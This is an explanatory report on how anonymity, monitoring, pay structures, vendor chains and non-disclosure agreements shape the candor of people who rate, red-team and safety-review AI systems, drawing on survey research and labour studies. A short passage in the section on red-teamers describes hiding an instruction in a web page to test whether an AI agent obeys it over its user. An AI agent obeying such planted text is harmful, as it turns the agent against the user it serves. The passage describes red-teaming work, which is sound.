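# How Anonymity, Monitoring, Pay and Employers Affect Honest Human Feedback on AI Systems

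## Who supplies human judgments about AI systems, and what candor means

Human feedback on AI systems consists of people's judgments about what those systems do, such as which of two answers is better, whether a chatbot gives dangerous help when a user presses for it, or whether a new model is safe enough to release. AI companies use these judgments to train and test their models and to decide whether to release them. A judgment used in any of these ways is an oversight signal. Its value depends partly on whether the person giving it reported what they thought. Many of these people work under contracts, deadlines and checks, for firms that can drop them at short notice. Researchers in survey methods, labour economics and auditing have long studied how such conditions affect honest reporting, but there is much less research on AI work itself.

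AI models now do part of this judging. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) reports that preference data from AI models performs about as well as human data in academic work. He adds that leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and that people still have to write the benchmarks and reference answers behind most tests.

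### Three roles

A rater scores, compares or labels AI outputs for pay, usually through a vendor that recruits and manages workers for an AI company. In an ordinary task, the rater reads a user's question and two answers from a model, and marks the better one. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a content marketer under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her job to ChatGPT and found work with Mercor, a vendor that places professionals with AI companies. On her first project, workers wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal, and each task took hours. On her second, she read chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English, and graded the chatbot on its tone and how well it followed instructions.

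Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes generic labelers, who work through large volumes of text and images, from experts such as doctors who label medical data. Some experts earn a great deal, with recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Workers may still lack other options when rates are high. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists among the workers professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market.

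A red-teamer tries to make a model fail or misbehave so that the company can find the fault. She might hide an instruction in a web page, send an AI agent to read it, and see whether the agent obeys the hidden text instead of its user. Then she writes up what she tried, what worked and how serious she thinks it is. She has a lot of discretion, since she decides which attempts to describe and when to stop looking. Some red-teamers are outside specialists and others come from the same pool as raters. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (a document released with the model about its abilities and risks), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

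A safety reviewer, inside or outside the company, assesses a model's risks and reports on them. One ordinary task is to read test results on, say, biological weapons, decide whether the model crosses a danger threshold that the company set in advance, and report the conclusion to management in writing. For such assessments, Anthropic uses automated tests, red-teaming and assessments by outsiders, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. People must still interpret the results and decide which tests to run. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses this threshold, and applied the matching protections to Opus 5 anyway. It ran no expert red-teaming or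 uplift trials on these weapons for Opus 5 because it judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was still stronger in that field. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

### From the AI company to the worker

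Raters rarely work directly for the company whose model they judge. In Lambert's account, the AI company signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on instructions, which are long documents full of priorities and corner cases. The vendor's workers then produce the data, which the vendor delivers in weekly batches. In his example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones.

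Nobody outside the industry knows the full extent of this trade. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the research organisation SOMO, Silva used public sources to find that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries between them. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run crowdwork platforms, where large pools of online workers complete tasks as independent contractors. The list is probably incomplete because in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used to develop their models.

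Raters and the companies that use their judgments often cannot identify each other. Katya's managers told her only that the work was for "the client". A 2023 investigation by The Verge, recounted by Privacy International, found that Kenyan workers on a platform called Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. Some of them did not know what they were training an AI to do, and their projects had names like "Crab Generation". Companies have a commercial motive for this secrecy. When Meta announced in 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google stopped working with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy and priorities. But the secrecy may leave a rater with no obvious person to tell when she notices a fault that her task does not cover.

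The chain can be shorter. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Raters could raise doubts about the instructions with the people who wrote them.

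Vendors depend on their clients much as workers depend on vendors. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Google supplied roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, citing efficiency. US workers on the project had won a raise a year earlier. Silva holds the large technology companies responsible for working conditions at their vendors. Amazon responded that its supplier standards require safe workplaces and respectful treatment. Appen said it had introduced rates at or above the local minimum wage, and Scale AI said its contributors are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work. This dispute is about pay and treatment rather than whether a worker can safely contradict a client, but a vendor that depends on two or three clients has an obvious interest in sending them what they expect.

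### How a choice between two answers becomes training data

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model writes answers A and B. The rater marks A as better, and the company stores the question with A as the "chosen" answer and B as the "rejected" one. The label records only that the rater preferred A to B; as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, on a scale of up to eight points in some early work, but the usual training method uses only which answer was chosen. OpenAI's researchers had labelers rank between four and nine answers at once and split every ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of nine answers yielded 36 comparisons.

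To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, s, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

With equal scores, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point, 88 per cent if by two and 95 per cent if by three. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

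A reward model learns to supply these scores. Developers usually make one by altering a language model so that it reads a question and an answer and outputs a single number. During training it scores both answers in a pair, and the formula converts the difference into a probability that the rater would pick the answer she picked. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 if the reward model gave her choice 73 per cent and 1.31 if it gave her choice 27 per cent. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty over the collection, which for InstructGPT covered some 33,000 prompts. The finished reward model can score answers that no person has read, and the company then trains its main model to write answers that score well. A few dozen people can therefore influence how a system answers everyone who uses it.

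According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes the learned reward as an approximation of human preferences and the true reward as unobserved. So if a rater picked A because she thought the vendor wanted A, the score comes to reflect in part what raters think vendors want, because the formula doesn't account for her reasons. Collecting many labels tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that lean one way. Raters can also have a reason to report strategically without any threat from an employer. The same survey notes that pooling judgments like this can itself create that incentive when raters' preferences differ.

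### Candor, accuracy, effort and obedience

Candor means reporting what one believes, including what the recipient may not want to hear. A report is accurate if it matches the facts, so a candid report can still be inaccurate. Effort is the work a person puts into forming the belief. A rater who clicks on A without reading either answer has no belief about them to report, though her label implies that she compared them. She could still be candid about not reading them if the form let her mark the task as unread. Obedience means applying the guidelines as written, whatever one thinks of them.

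A rater may prefer an answer about a treaty because it sounds authoritative and she believes the date it gives, which is wrong. Her label is candid but inaccurate. Promising her anonymity would not improve it, though giving her a reference book might. Managers who treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty will often find raters who made honest mistakes like hers, or who simply have different tastes. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test, and any two of them still agreed only about 73 per cent of the time.

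Obedience is harder to separate from candor. A rater may be told to favour the more helpful answer but think the rule is a mistake because some helpful answers are dangerous. OpenAI's labelers worked under a similar rule. For potentially harmful requests, the researchers prioritised helpfulness in the training data, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". A labeler following the instructions could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

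Whether a rater is candid depends on what the company asked her. If the form asks which answer is better under the guidelines, she answers honestly by applying them, even if she objects to one of the rules. She is not candid if the company asks her opinion of that rule, or gives her a box for comments on it, and she writes that it is fine. Real instructions tend to blur the two questions. OpenAI's labelers relied on both written rules and "their best judgment", and Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional crowd-workers follow their instructions or "their innate values". The company cannot tell from the label alone which of these a rater followed. A comment box helps, and one of Anthropic's early interfaces let raters add notes on a conversation, but a standard reward model learns only from the rater's choice.

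The last case is a safety reviewer who reports on ten tests. She accurately describes the nine that went well but leaves out the tenth, in which the model helped a tester get around a safeguard. An auditor who checked each sentence of her report against the evidence would find no error, but she has not been candid, because she will leave management believing something she does not believe herself. Some omissions are legitimate, since a report has a limited scope and some details would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk from misaligned models is limited, has one section on the scope of its redactions and another on the limitations of its argument. A reviewer who says she has withheld a serious finding for security reasons is still candid. She stops being candid when she withholds something she believes would change the reader's decision and lets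 the reader think the account is complete.

### A rule for when people report the truth

Consider someone who holds a belief and has to choose between reporting it and giving the safe answer, meaning the one least likely to cause her trouble. A simple rule, in the style of an economist's cost-benefit calculation, says that she reports the truth when:

expected pay for the truth + value she places on telling it − (chance of being identified × loss that would follow) ≥ expected pay for the safe answer

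All of these quantities are as she sees them, so if workers expect to be punished for dissent, a vendor that never punishes it will get the same silence as one that does.

Suppose a rater earns $1 for each label the vendor accepts. She thinks her honest answer has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance and the safe answer 95 per cent, so honesty costs her 25 cents in expected pay. She is certain to be identified, because the vendor knows who produced every label, and she expects honesty to cost her another 10 cents in future work. She will answer honestly only if doing so is worth at least 35 cents to her. A safety reviewer on a salary earns the same this month whatever she writes, so her immediate pay doesn't affect the choice. But if she sees a 20 per cent chance that someone will trace a damaging report to her, and would lose $50,000 if they did, telling the truth must be worth at least $10,000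 to her. If the chance were 2 per cent, that figure would be $1,000.

| Pressure or protection | What it changes in the rule |
|---|---|
| Anonymity: nobody can link the report to its author | Lowers the chance of being identified |
| Confidentiality: someone can make the link but promises not to reveal it | Lowers that chance as far as the author trusts the promise |
| Contracts that forbid disclosure or criticism | Raise the loss, mainly for reports that reach outsiders |
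| Recording how a person works, for example with screenshots | Raises the chance of being identified |
| Pay that depends on matching other raters or an official answer | Raises the expected pay for the safe answer |
| Time limits and pay per task | Lower the hourly pay for the truth when it takes longer to work out |
| Dependence on one employer or client | Raises the loss, and the pay for the safe answer if it brings repeat work |
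| Legal protection against retaliation | Lowers the loss |
| A reporting channel that leads to action | Raises the value of telling the truth |

The vendor knows who produced each label, so most raters' chance of being identified is already close to 100 per cent. More monitoring can hardly raise that chance, and it affects raters mainly through pay and access to work. Safety reviewers have more to gain from anonymity in principle, but a report on an unreleased model may have only three or four possible authors.

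The rule ignores habit. A rater on her four-hundredth comparison of the day probably isn't weighing anything. It also handles loyalty badly. A reviewer who believes in her company's mission may soften a finding with no thought of reward. We could say that she places a lower value on telling the truth, but if that value can absorb every motive, the rule no longer predicts anything. The most serious gap is self-deception. The rule covers only whether people report what they believe, but a reviewer under pressure may first persuade herself that a bad result was a fluke, then sincerely report that the model looks safe. Anonymity and legal protection don't help in this case, because she is already reporting what she believes.

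## Anonymity and confidentiality

Companies that want frank reports often promise anonymity, but people use the word for several different arrangements. It can mean that nobody can link a report to its author, or only that the report is confidential, meaning someone can make the link but promises not to reveal it. It can also mean that the report is pseudonymous, with a stable label such as a number replacing the name, so readers can tell which reports come from the same person but not who wrote them. Somebody usually keeps a key that matches labels to names, so the same report can be pseudonymous to one reader and identifiable to another. A promise of anonymity is therefore unclear unless the company specifies who cannot link reports to their authors.

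### Who can link a report to a person

An AI company may know a rater only as worker 4471, while the vendor has her name and bank details and may have checked her identity documents. She is pseudonymous to the AI company but not to the vendor, and she is protected only by the vendor's promise not to share the key that links her number to her name.

That promise does little to protect her from the loss she is most likely to face. If the AI company dislikes her labels, it can ask the vendor to take worker 4471 off the project without knowing her name. It can't use the number alone to sue her or warn other employers about her. For raters, then, the "chance of being identified" in the rule for truthful reporting is the chance that someone who can hurt them can act on whatever identifies them, even if it is only a worker number.

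Suppose a safety team of nine people fills in a survey about their company's next release. The survey software stores no names or email addresses, and management calls the survey anonymous. One team member writes long sentences full of semicolons and calls every weak result "suggestive". Her manager has read her memos for two years and recognises her comment at once. Her comment was not anonymous, and it was not confidential either, because nobody had promised to keep her identity secret if they guessed it. Her colleagues also lose a little protection, since the manager now has only eight candidates for each of the other comments. If the survey also asked about specialism and length of service, some answers may identify a single person.

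Scores can reveal a person's answer even without written comments. Suppose the nine rate their confidence in the release process, and the average is 7.0 out of 10. A tenth person joins, and the next average is 6.5. If the others haven't changed their minds, the total has gone from 63 to 65, so the newcomer gave a 2. And if all nine give the lowest score, the manager knows how each of them answered without matching any form to a person.

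A company can publish results only for larger groups, drop the background questions, or have an outsider paraphrase the comments before management reads them. Each step removes detail that management might need. For a team of nine, it would be more honest to call the survey confidential than anonymous, and to tell the team who will read the raw answers.

### What survey researchers learned from sensitive questions

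Most of the measured evidence on privacy and honesty comes from surveys about drugs, sex and crime. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of this research, concludes that misreporting on such topics is quite common and depends largely on whether people have anything embarrassing to report and on the survey's design.

The best-studied design change is self-administration, in which people write or type their answers instead of telling an interviewer. Across seven studies, Tourangeau and Yan found that it raised reports of illicit drug use by a median factor of 1.3, according to Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*. If 10 per cent of people admit to drug use in front of an interviewer, a factor of 1.3 means that 13 per cent admit to it on a form. The survey methodologist Yan (2016), in *Asking Sensitive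 Questions in Surveys*, collected further comparisons, which vary widely:

| What people reported | Without an interviewer | With an interviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having smoked 100 cigarettes | Text message | Telephone | 1.08 |
| A criminal conviction | Mail | Face to face | 1.16 |
| Marijuana use | Automated phone call | Telephone | 1.26 |
| Marijuana use | Computer with headphones | Face to face | 1.48 |
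| Same-gender sexual experience | Automated phone call | Telephone | 1.56 |
| Cocaine use | Computer with headphones | Face to face | 1.81 |
| Number of sexual partners | Computer with headphones | Face to face | 1.93 |

Researchers usually assume that more admissions mean more honesty, which is reasonable for behaviour people want to hide. But in one experiment that Yan cites, changing the answer options doubled the average number of sexual partners people reported over five years, with no change in privacy. The average was 2.6 when the highest option was "5 and more", and 5.3 when it was "100 and more". An experiment by Tourangeau and Smith on more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois, gives the assumption some independent support. Self-administration tended to narrow the gap between the numbers of partners that men and women reported. Those numbers should roughly match in the population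 as a whole, so a narrower gap suggests better answers.

Gnambs and Kaspar tested whether people report more sensitive behaviour on a computer than on paper when they answer without an interviewer. They pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with about 125,000 people. Computers raised reports of sensitive behaviour by a factor of 1.19 overall, 1.17 for substance use and 1.29 for sexual behaviour. For delinquency (1.14) and for having been a victim (1.07), the difference could have been chance. The effect was larger for more sensitive behaviour. In the American samples, the predicted factor was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were taking the survey nearby.

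A computer file is no harder to trace than a sheet of paper, and probably easier, so how private people feel seems to be what matters. Gnambs and Kaspar cite an experiment in which people's answers changed when they believed a human was observing them, whether or not one was. But privacy doesn't guarantee honest answers. They also note that surveys put smoking rates up to 9 percentage points below the rates biological tests show, and that people under-report even in anonymous surveys where they have nothing to fear. Some people may not want to admit the behaviour to themselves.

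Very little of this research tests anonymity in the strict sense. A person who answers by mail has no interviewer in front of her, but the researchers still have her address. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, argue that many people will answer a sensitive question as long as the answer isn't tied to their identity. But they tested letting people enter their own answers on a tablet, which mainly keeps an interviewer from hearing the answers.

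This evidence suggests that moving to written answers would do little for AI raters, who already type their answers alone at a screen. It might help safety reviewers more. A reviewer whose manager asks each person in a meeting whether they object to a release is in much the same position as a survey respondent being asked about cocaine use by an interviewer, and a written form would probably draw out more objections. It is hard to say how many more, because the reviewer may be risking her job, whereas the survey respondents mostly risked embarrassment in front of a stranger.

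### Private ratings that stopped being private

A closer parallel to paid evaluation comes from a large online market for freelance work, where employers rate the people they hire. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) uses data from the market's first decade and reports that the share of workers who received a perfect five stars rose from 33 per cent to 85 per cent in six years. The platform already guarded against revenge by revealing the employer's and the worker's ratings of each other simultaneously. Even so, a fifth of employers in a platform survey said they had felt pressure to leave more positive feedback.

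In April 2013, the platform began asking employers, after the usual public rating, whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project. It told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. The platform knew who had answered, so the answers were confidential but not anonymous.

About 15 per cent of employers said they would probably or definitely not rehire the worker, but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 29 per cent gave one star in public and 28 per cent gave four stars or more. Of those who would definitely rehire, about 96 per cent gave a public rating at or near five stars. Because the errors almost always made public ratings too high, collecting more of these ratings would not have removed the bias.

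The platform switched the private question to a scale of 0 to 10 in June 2014. Over the following months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly, so employers were growing less satisfied but rating more generously in public.

In March 2015 the platform began showing average private scores on workers' profiles. To protect employers, it updated a worker's average only after every five new scores, so the worker couldn't tell who had given which. (As with the nine-person team, this protection fails if all five employers give the lowest possible score.) Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in a revised version of the paper, used the change as a natural experiment. To check whether scores rose because work had improved, they trained a statistical model on earlier reviews to predict an employer's private score from her written comments. After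 the change, actual scores averaged 0.13 points above the predicted ones. That is only about 8 per cent of a standard deviation, but the gap widened month by month. In the 2019 version, the economists projected that if the trend continued, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

Their explanation rests on a simple inequality. An employer who received bad work reports it only if:

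value she places on honesty > share of the harm that comes back to her × harm to the worker

Suppose honesty is worth $2 to an employer, and she bears 5 per cent of any harm to the worker through complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. If a bad score costs the worker $30 in future wages, it costs her $1.50, so she tells the truth. At $60, it costs her $3, and she doesn't. Private scores did workers little harm while nobody outside the platform saw them, so even a weak preference for honesty was enough to keep employers truthful. Publishing the scores raised the harm. Batching could protect employers from complaints, but not from feeling bad about hurting someone.

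The economists argue that if employers had feared only revenge, batching should have kept their scores honest. They infer that much of the pressure came from a wish not to harm the worker. That is plausible, though they also mention that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered, or offering to redo bad work in return for a good score. Some employers may also have doubted that batching would keep them anonymous.

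The rule for truthful reporting left out harm to other people, and this study suggests it should be included. How much that harm matters depends on the job. A rater who marks answer B as worse than answer A hurts nobody she can picture, and the economists suggest that this is why ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out than ratings of people. A senior rater who grades other raters' work is in the same position as the employers in the study, and so is a safety reviewer whose report could delay a product that her friends have spent a year building. Hiding the reviewer's name would not remove her reason to soften the report, because the delay would still hurt her friends.

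### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Yan traces to a 1965 paper by Warner, lets researchers ask a sensitive question without learning any individual's true answer, even if they know who filled in each form. In the version easiest to follow, a coin flip decides whether a person answers truthfully.

Suppose an industry body asks 200 safety reviewers whether they have ever left a serious finding out of a report because of who would read it. Each reviewer tosses a coin in private and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth, but answers truthfully if it lands tails. Of the 200 reviewers, 120 answer "yes".

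About 100 of them should have tossed heads, which accounts for 100 of the "yes" answers. The other 20 came from the 100 or so who tossed tails and told the truth, so the estimated true rate is 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. Written as a formula:

P(yes) = ½ + ½ × true rate, so true rate = 2 × P(yes) − 1 = 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20

A "yes" does not expose anyone. If the true rate is 20 per cent, about 40 of the 120 people who said "yes" have left out a finding. A manager who sees a "yes" should therefore put the chance that the person left one out at one in three, up from one in five before the survey. A "no" clears the person completely, because she must have tossed tails and answered truthfully.

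The coin makes the estimate less precise. If 200 people all answer a direct question honestly, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. With the coin, the standard error of the "yes" share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, and the formula doubles it to 6.9 points.

| | Direct question, all honest | Coin method, all follow the rules |
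|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Standard error | 2.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 95% interval | 14% to 26% | 6% to 34% |
| Reviewers needed for a standard error of 2.8 points | 200 | 1,200 |

This comparison favours the direct question because it assumes honest answers, while the coin method is designed for cases in which people lie. Suppose the true rate among 200 reviewers is 20 per cent. If half of those with something to admit denied it, the direct question would give an estimate of about 10 per cent, with a narrow interval that could make the wrong figure look reliable. The coin method has the smaller typical error once roughly a third of those with something to admit would deny it.

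The method works only if people follow the coin toss. A reviewer with nothing to hide who tosses heads has to say "yes" to a false accusation, and she may refuse. About 80 of the 200 would be in that position. If ten of them said "no" instead, the count of "yes" answers would drop to 110 and the estimate would halve to 10 per cent. Yan notes both the added variance and the problem of people who ignore or misunderstand the instructions. She also cites studies in which the method improved reporting of false tax returns, theft and the smuggling of liquor in Norway.

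Another indirect method uses a list instead of a coin. Researchers give half the respondents a list of, say, four harmless activities and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many of the activities they have done. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 per cent have done the sensitive activity. According to Yan, this approach improved reporting of employee theft and unethical behaviour at work, but it also needs large samples.

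An industry body or a large vendor could use either method to estimate what share of reviewers have left out a serious finding, but not to learn what the findings were. The methods would not help the team of nine, for whom the coin method would have a standard error of about 33 percentage points.

### The case against anonymity

When a safety reviewer reports anonymously that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, her report is urgent but hard to use. The engineers need to know the prompt she used, the version of the model and the number of attempts it took, but they can't ask her. A hotline that lets her log back in to answer questions would help, provided she logs back in.

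Anonymity also makes sabotage easier. A competitor's employee or an angry former rater could submit invented failures, and one person with five accounts could pass for five people who agree. Vendors find careless raters by comparing each person's labels with other evidence, which is impossible if nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. A pseudonym is enough for this, because the vendor doesn't need to know who worker 4471 is to see that she approves every answer within two seconds. If an outside party keeps the list matching pseudonyms to names, a company can check a rater's record and send her questions through that party without learning her name.

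The remaining worry is that people who are not accountable for their judgments may be careless or rude. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in scientific peer review, at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*. The three or four reviewers of each paper submitted separate reviews, then discussed the paper in writing on a forum. The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two groups, and reviewers could see each other's names during the discussion in only one of them. Each group had 289 reviewers and more than 300 papers.

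Authors did not learn their reviewers' names in either group, so the trial did not test what happens when reviewers must sign criticism that the author will read. The meta-reviewers, who oversee the discussions, saw everyone's names in both groups, so even reviewers who were anonymous to their peers were still accountable to someone above them.

Under those conditions, anonymity did no visible harm. The researchers used a language model to rate the politeness of posts on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.73 in the anonymous group and 3.71 in the named group. Anonymous reviewers wrote slightly more, with 0.53 posts per paper compared with 0.46, though the difference just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

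Seniority mattered less when names were hidden. For papers with both senior and junior reviewers, the researchers checked whose original score came closest to the final decision. A senior reviewer came closest, with no junior reviewer tied, for 50 per cent of papers in the named group and 40 per cent in the anonymous group (p = 0.04). Junior reviewers posted about equally often in both groups, and the extra posts came mostly from senior reviewers. Perhaps people gave an argument less weight when they couldn't see that a professor had made it. The trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so it can't show whether the decisions got better. A single p-value of 0.04 is also modest evidence when several outcomes were tested.

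Anonymous reviewers did not report feeling freer to express their opinions. They rated their comfort in doing so at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.10 for named reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered the survey. Respondents ranked feeling safe to speak up as the most important consideration in setting the policy, and on average they mildly preferred anonymity.

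The trial also suggests that anonymity can prevent some dishonesty, which complicates the worry about sabotage. Of 167 respondents, 12 said they had encountered dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, nearly all of them at other venues. The researchers gave the example of an author who colludes with a friend among the reviewers and then presses the others to accept the paper, which is harder when names are hidden.

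An AI company could copy this arrangement for a panel of outside safety reviewers, with only the chair knowing the reviewers' names. Rastogi and colleagues give some reason to expect that the most senior person's first impression would then carry less weight. But members of a nine-person team who read each other's work every week would soon guess who was who.

### Asking raters about their background

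Some researchers want to know more about raters, because people with different lives read the same sentence differently, and a label alone doesn't show this. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies, to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. The participants then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained why. The task took 32 minutes on average, and five people gave hour-long interviews afterwards.

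Many participants wrote detailed and personal explanations. One had called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people fluent in a second language. Others found the questions painful or awkward. A woman told the interviewers that sharing intimate information was uncomfortable "until I was reassured that Prolific would not share my data". This was a promise of confidentiality rather than anonymity, since Prolific could still link her account to her. Another participant said that typing alone at a computer made him much more comfortable, which fits the survey research on self-administration.

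Some participants wrote almost nothing. One man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a choice to hold back because of discomfort, doubt about whether identity should matter, or the pressure to work quickly in crowd work, but this man may equally have been bored. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not vary participants' anonymity, so it shows how some raters experience such questions but not how often privacy changes their answers.

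In a larger study with a comparison group, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people label possibly hateful posts. Before labelling, 60 of them talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic and received a short written summary of what they had said. The other 44 answered questions about their background only after labelling. People who had talked about themselves first rated the posts as more harmful, 3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale, and agreed with each other less. They may have noticed harms they would otherwise have missed, or guessed that the researchers wanted harsher ratings. Munir and colleagues think the lower agreement counts against the second explanation, since people trying to please the researchers would have shifted their ratings in the same way. The harsher ratings still don't show that these people were more candid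 than the others, because talking about their lives may have changed what they believed about the posts, and both groups may have reported their beliefs honestly.

Background details also make people easier to identify. Arzberger and colleagues warn that even pseudonymised data can expose someone once a reader combines enough facts. In their own sample of 30 participants, 17 described themselves as white, 10 as black, and the other three each gave a unique answer. Anyone with a list of participants and their ethnicities could identify those three from that answer alone. Munir and colleagues used Prolific IDs only for payment and removed them from the data they released, and they planned to check the written accounts for identifying details before publication.

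## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

The word "confidentiality" covers both promises that protect a rater and promises that protect a company. Prolific protects a rater when it promises not to share her data, while a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) protects a company by requiring her to keep its information secret. Both can apply to one person at the same time. For example, a vendor may hide a red-teamer's name from the AI company while her contract forbids her to tell anyone else what she found. Hiding her name makes it safer for her to report a fault, but the contract puts her at risk if she reports it to the wrong person.

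### What each agreement forbids

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing. Suppose a former safety reviewer who signed both writes that the argument in her old employer's published report is weak. She has broken the non-disparagement agreement but not the NDA, because she used only public information. If she instead praises an unreleased model and mentions its size, she has probably broken only the NDA.

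Neither agreement can usually stop a worker from giving the authorities evidence of lawbreaking, because statutes often override the contract. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, has rules against NDAs that discourage employees from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Speak Out Act of 2022 also restricts NDAs in sexual harassment cases, according to Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*. An unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet, because a worker without a lawyer may obey what she signed, or what she remembers of it.

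### What raters and moderators sign

Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee work with Equidem, a human rights organisation that investigates labour conditions. For Equidem's report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), researchers interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Some were data labellers, whose work overlaps with that of raters, and others were content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules. According to Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, 42 interviewees worked at firms subcontracted by Meta, 24 at firms working for TikTok's owner ByteDance, and 17 at firms working for OpenAI.

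In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached (71 per cent) declined to talk, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya (62 per cent). Asked why, local organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association said that many workers come to the group "shaking, terrified by what they've signed".

Some of the workers who did talk believed their agreements covered far more than trade secrets. A Kenyan labeller called Onyango, whose work came from Meta and OpenAI, said he couldn't share anything with his family. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares about the material and feared that discussing it in therapy would break the agreement.

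The refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look. The people who refused did not give the explanation themselves, and 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that the Data Labelers Association campaigns against strict NDAs. Workers on short contracts have other reasons to avoid a stranger asking about their employer, such as fear of losing the job or lack of time. Equidem had no comparison group of workers without NDAs. The interviews are better evidence that some workers believe an NDA covers conversations with relatives and therapists.

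In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's (2025) summary, the companies' replies concern working conditions rather than NDAs. Meta said it takes support for content reviewers seriously and requires vendors to have trained practitioners on site at all hours. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

Researchers rarely get to read the contracts, and some of the people who signed them don't either. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained several through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The researchers argued that employment records are personal data, and that the law protected workers in Africa because their employers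 had offices in Europe and moved personal data into or out of Europe.

Three former workers in Kenya sent requests to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, and two in Nigeria sent requests to Sama, an American one. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. The correspondence ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link to its request form.

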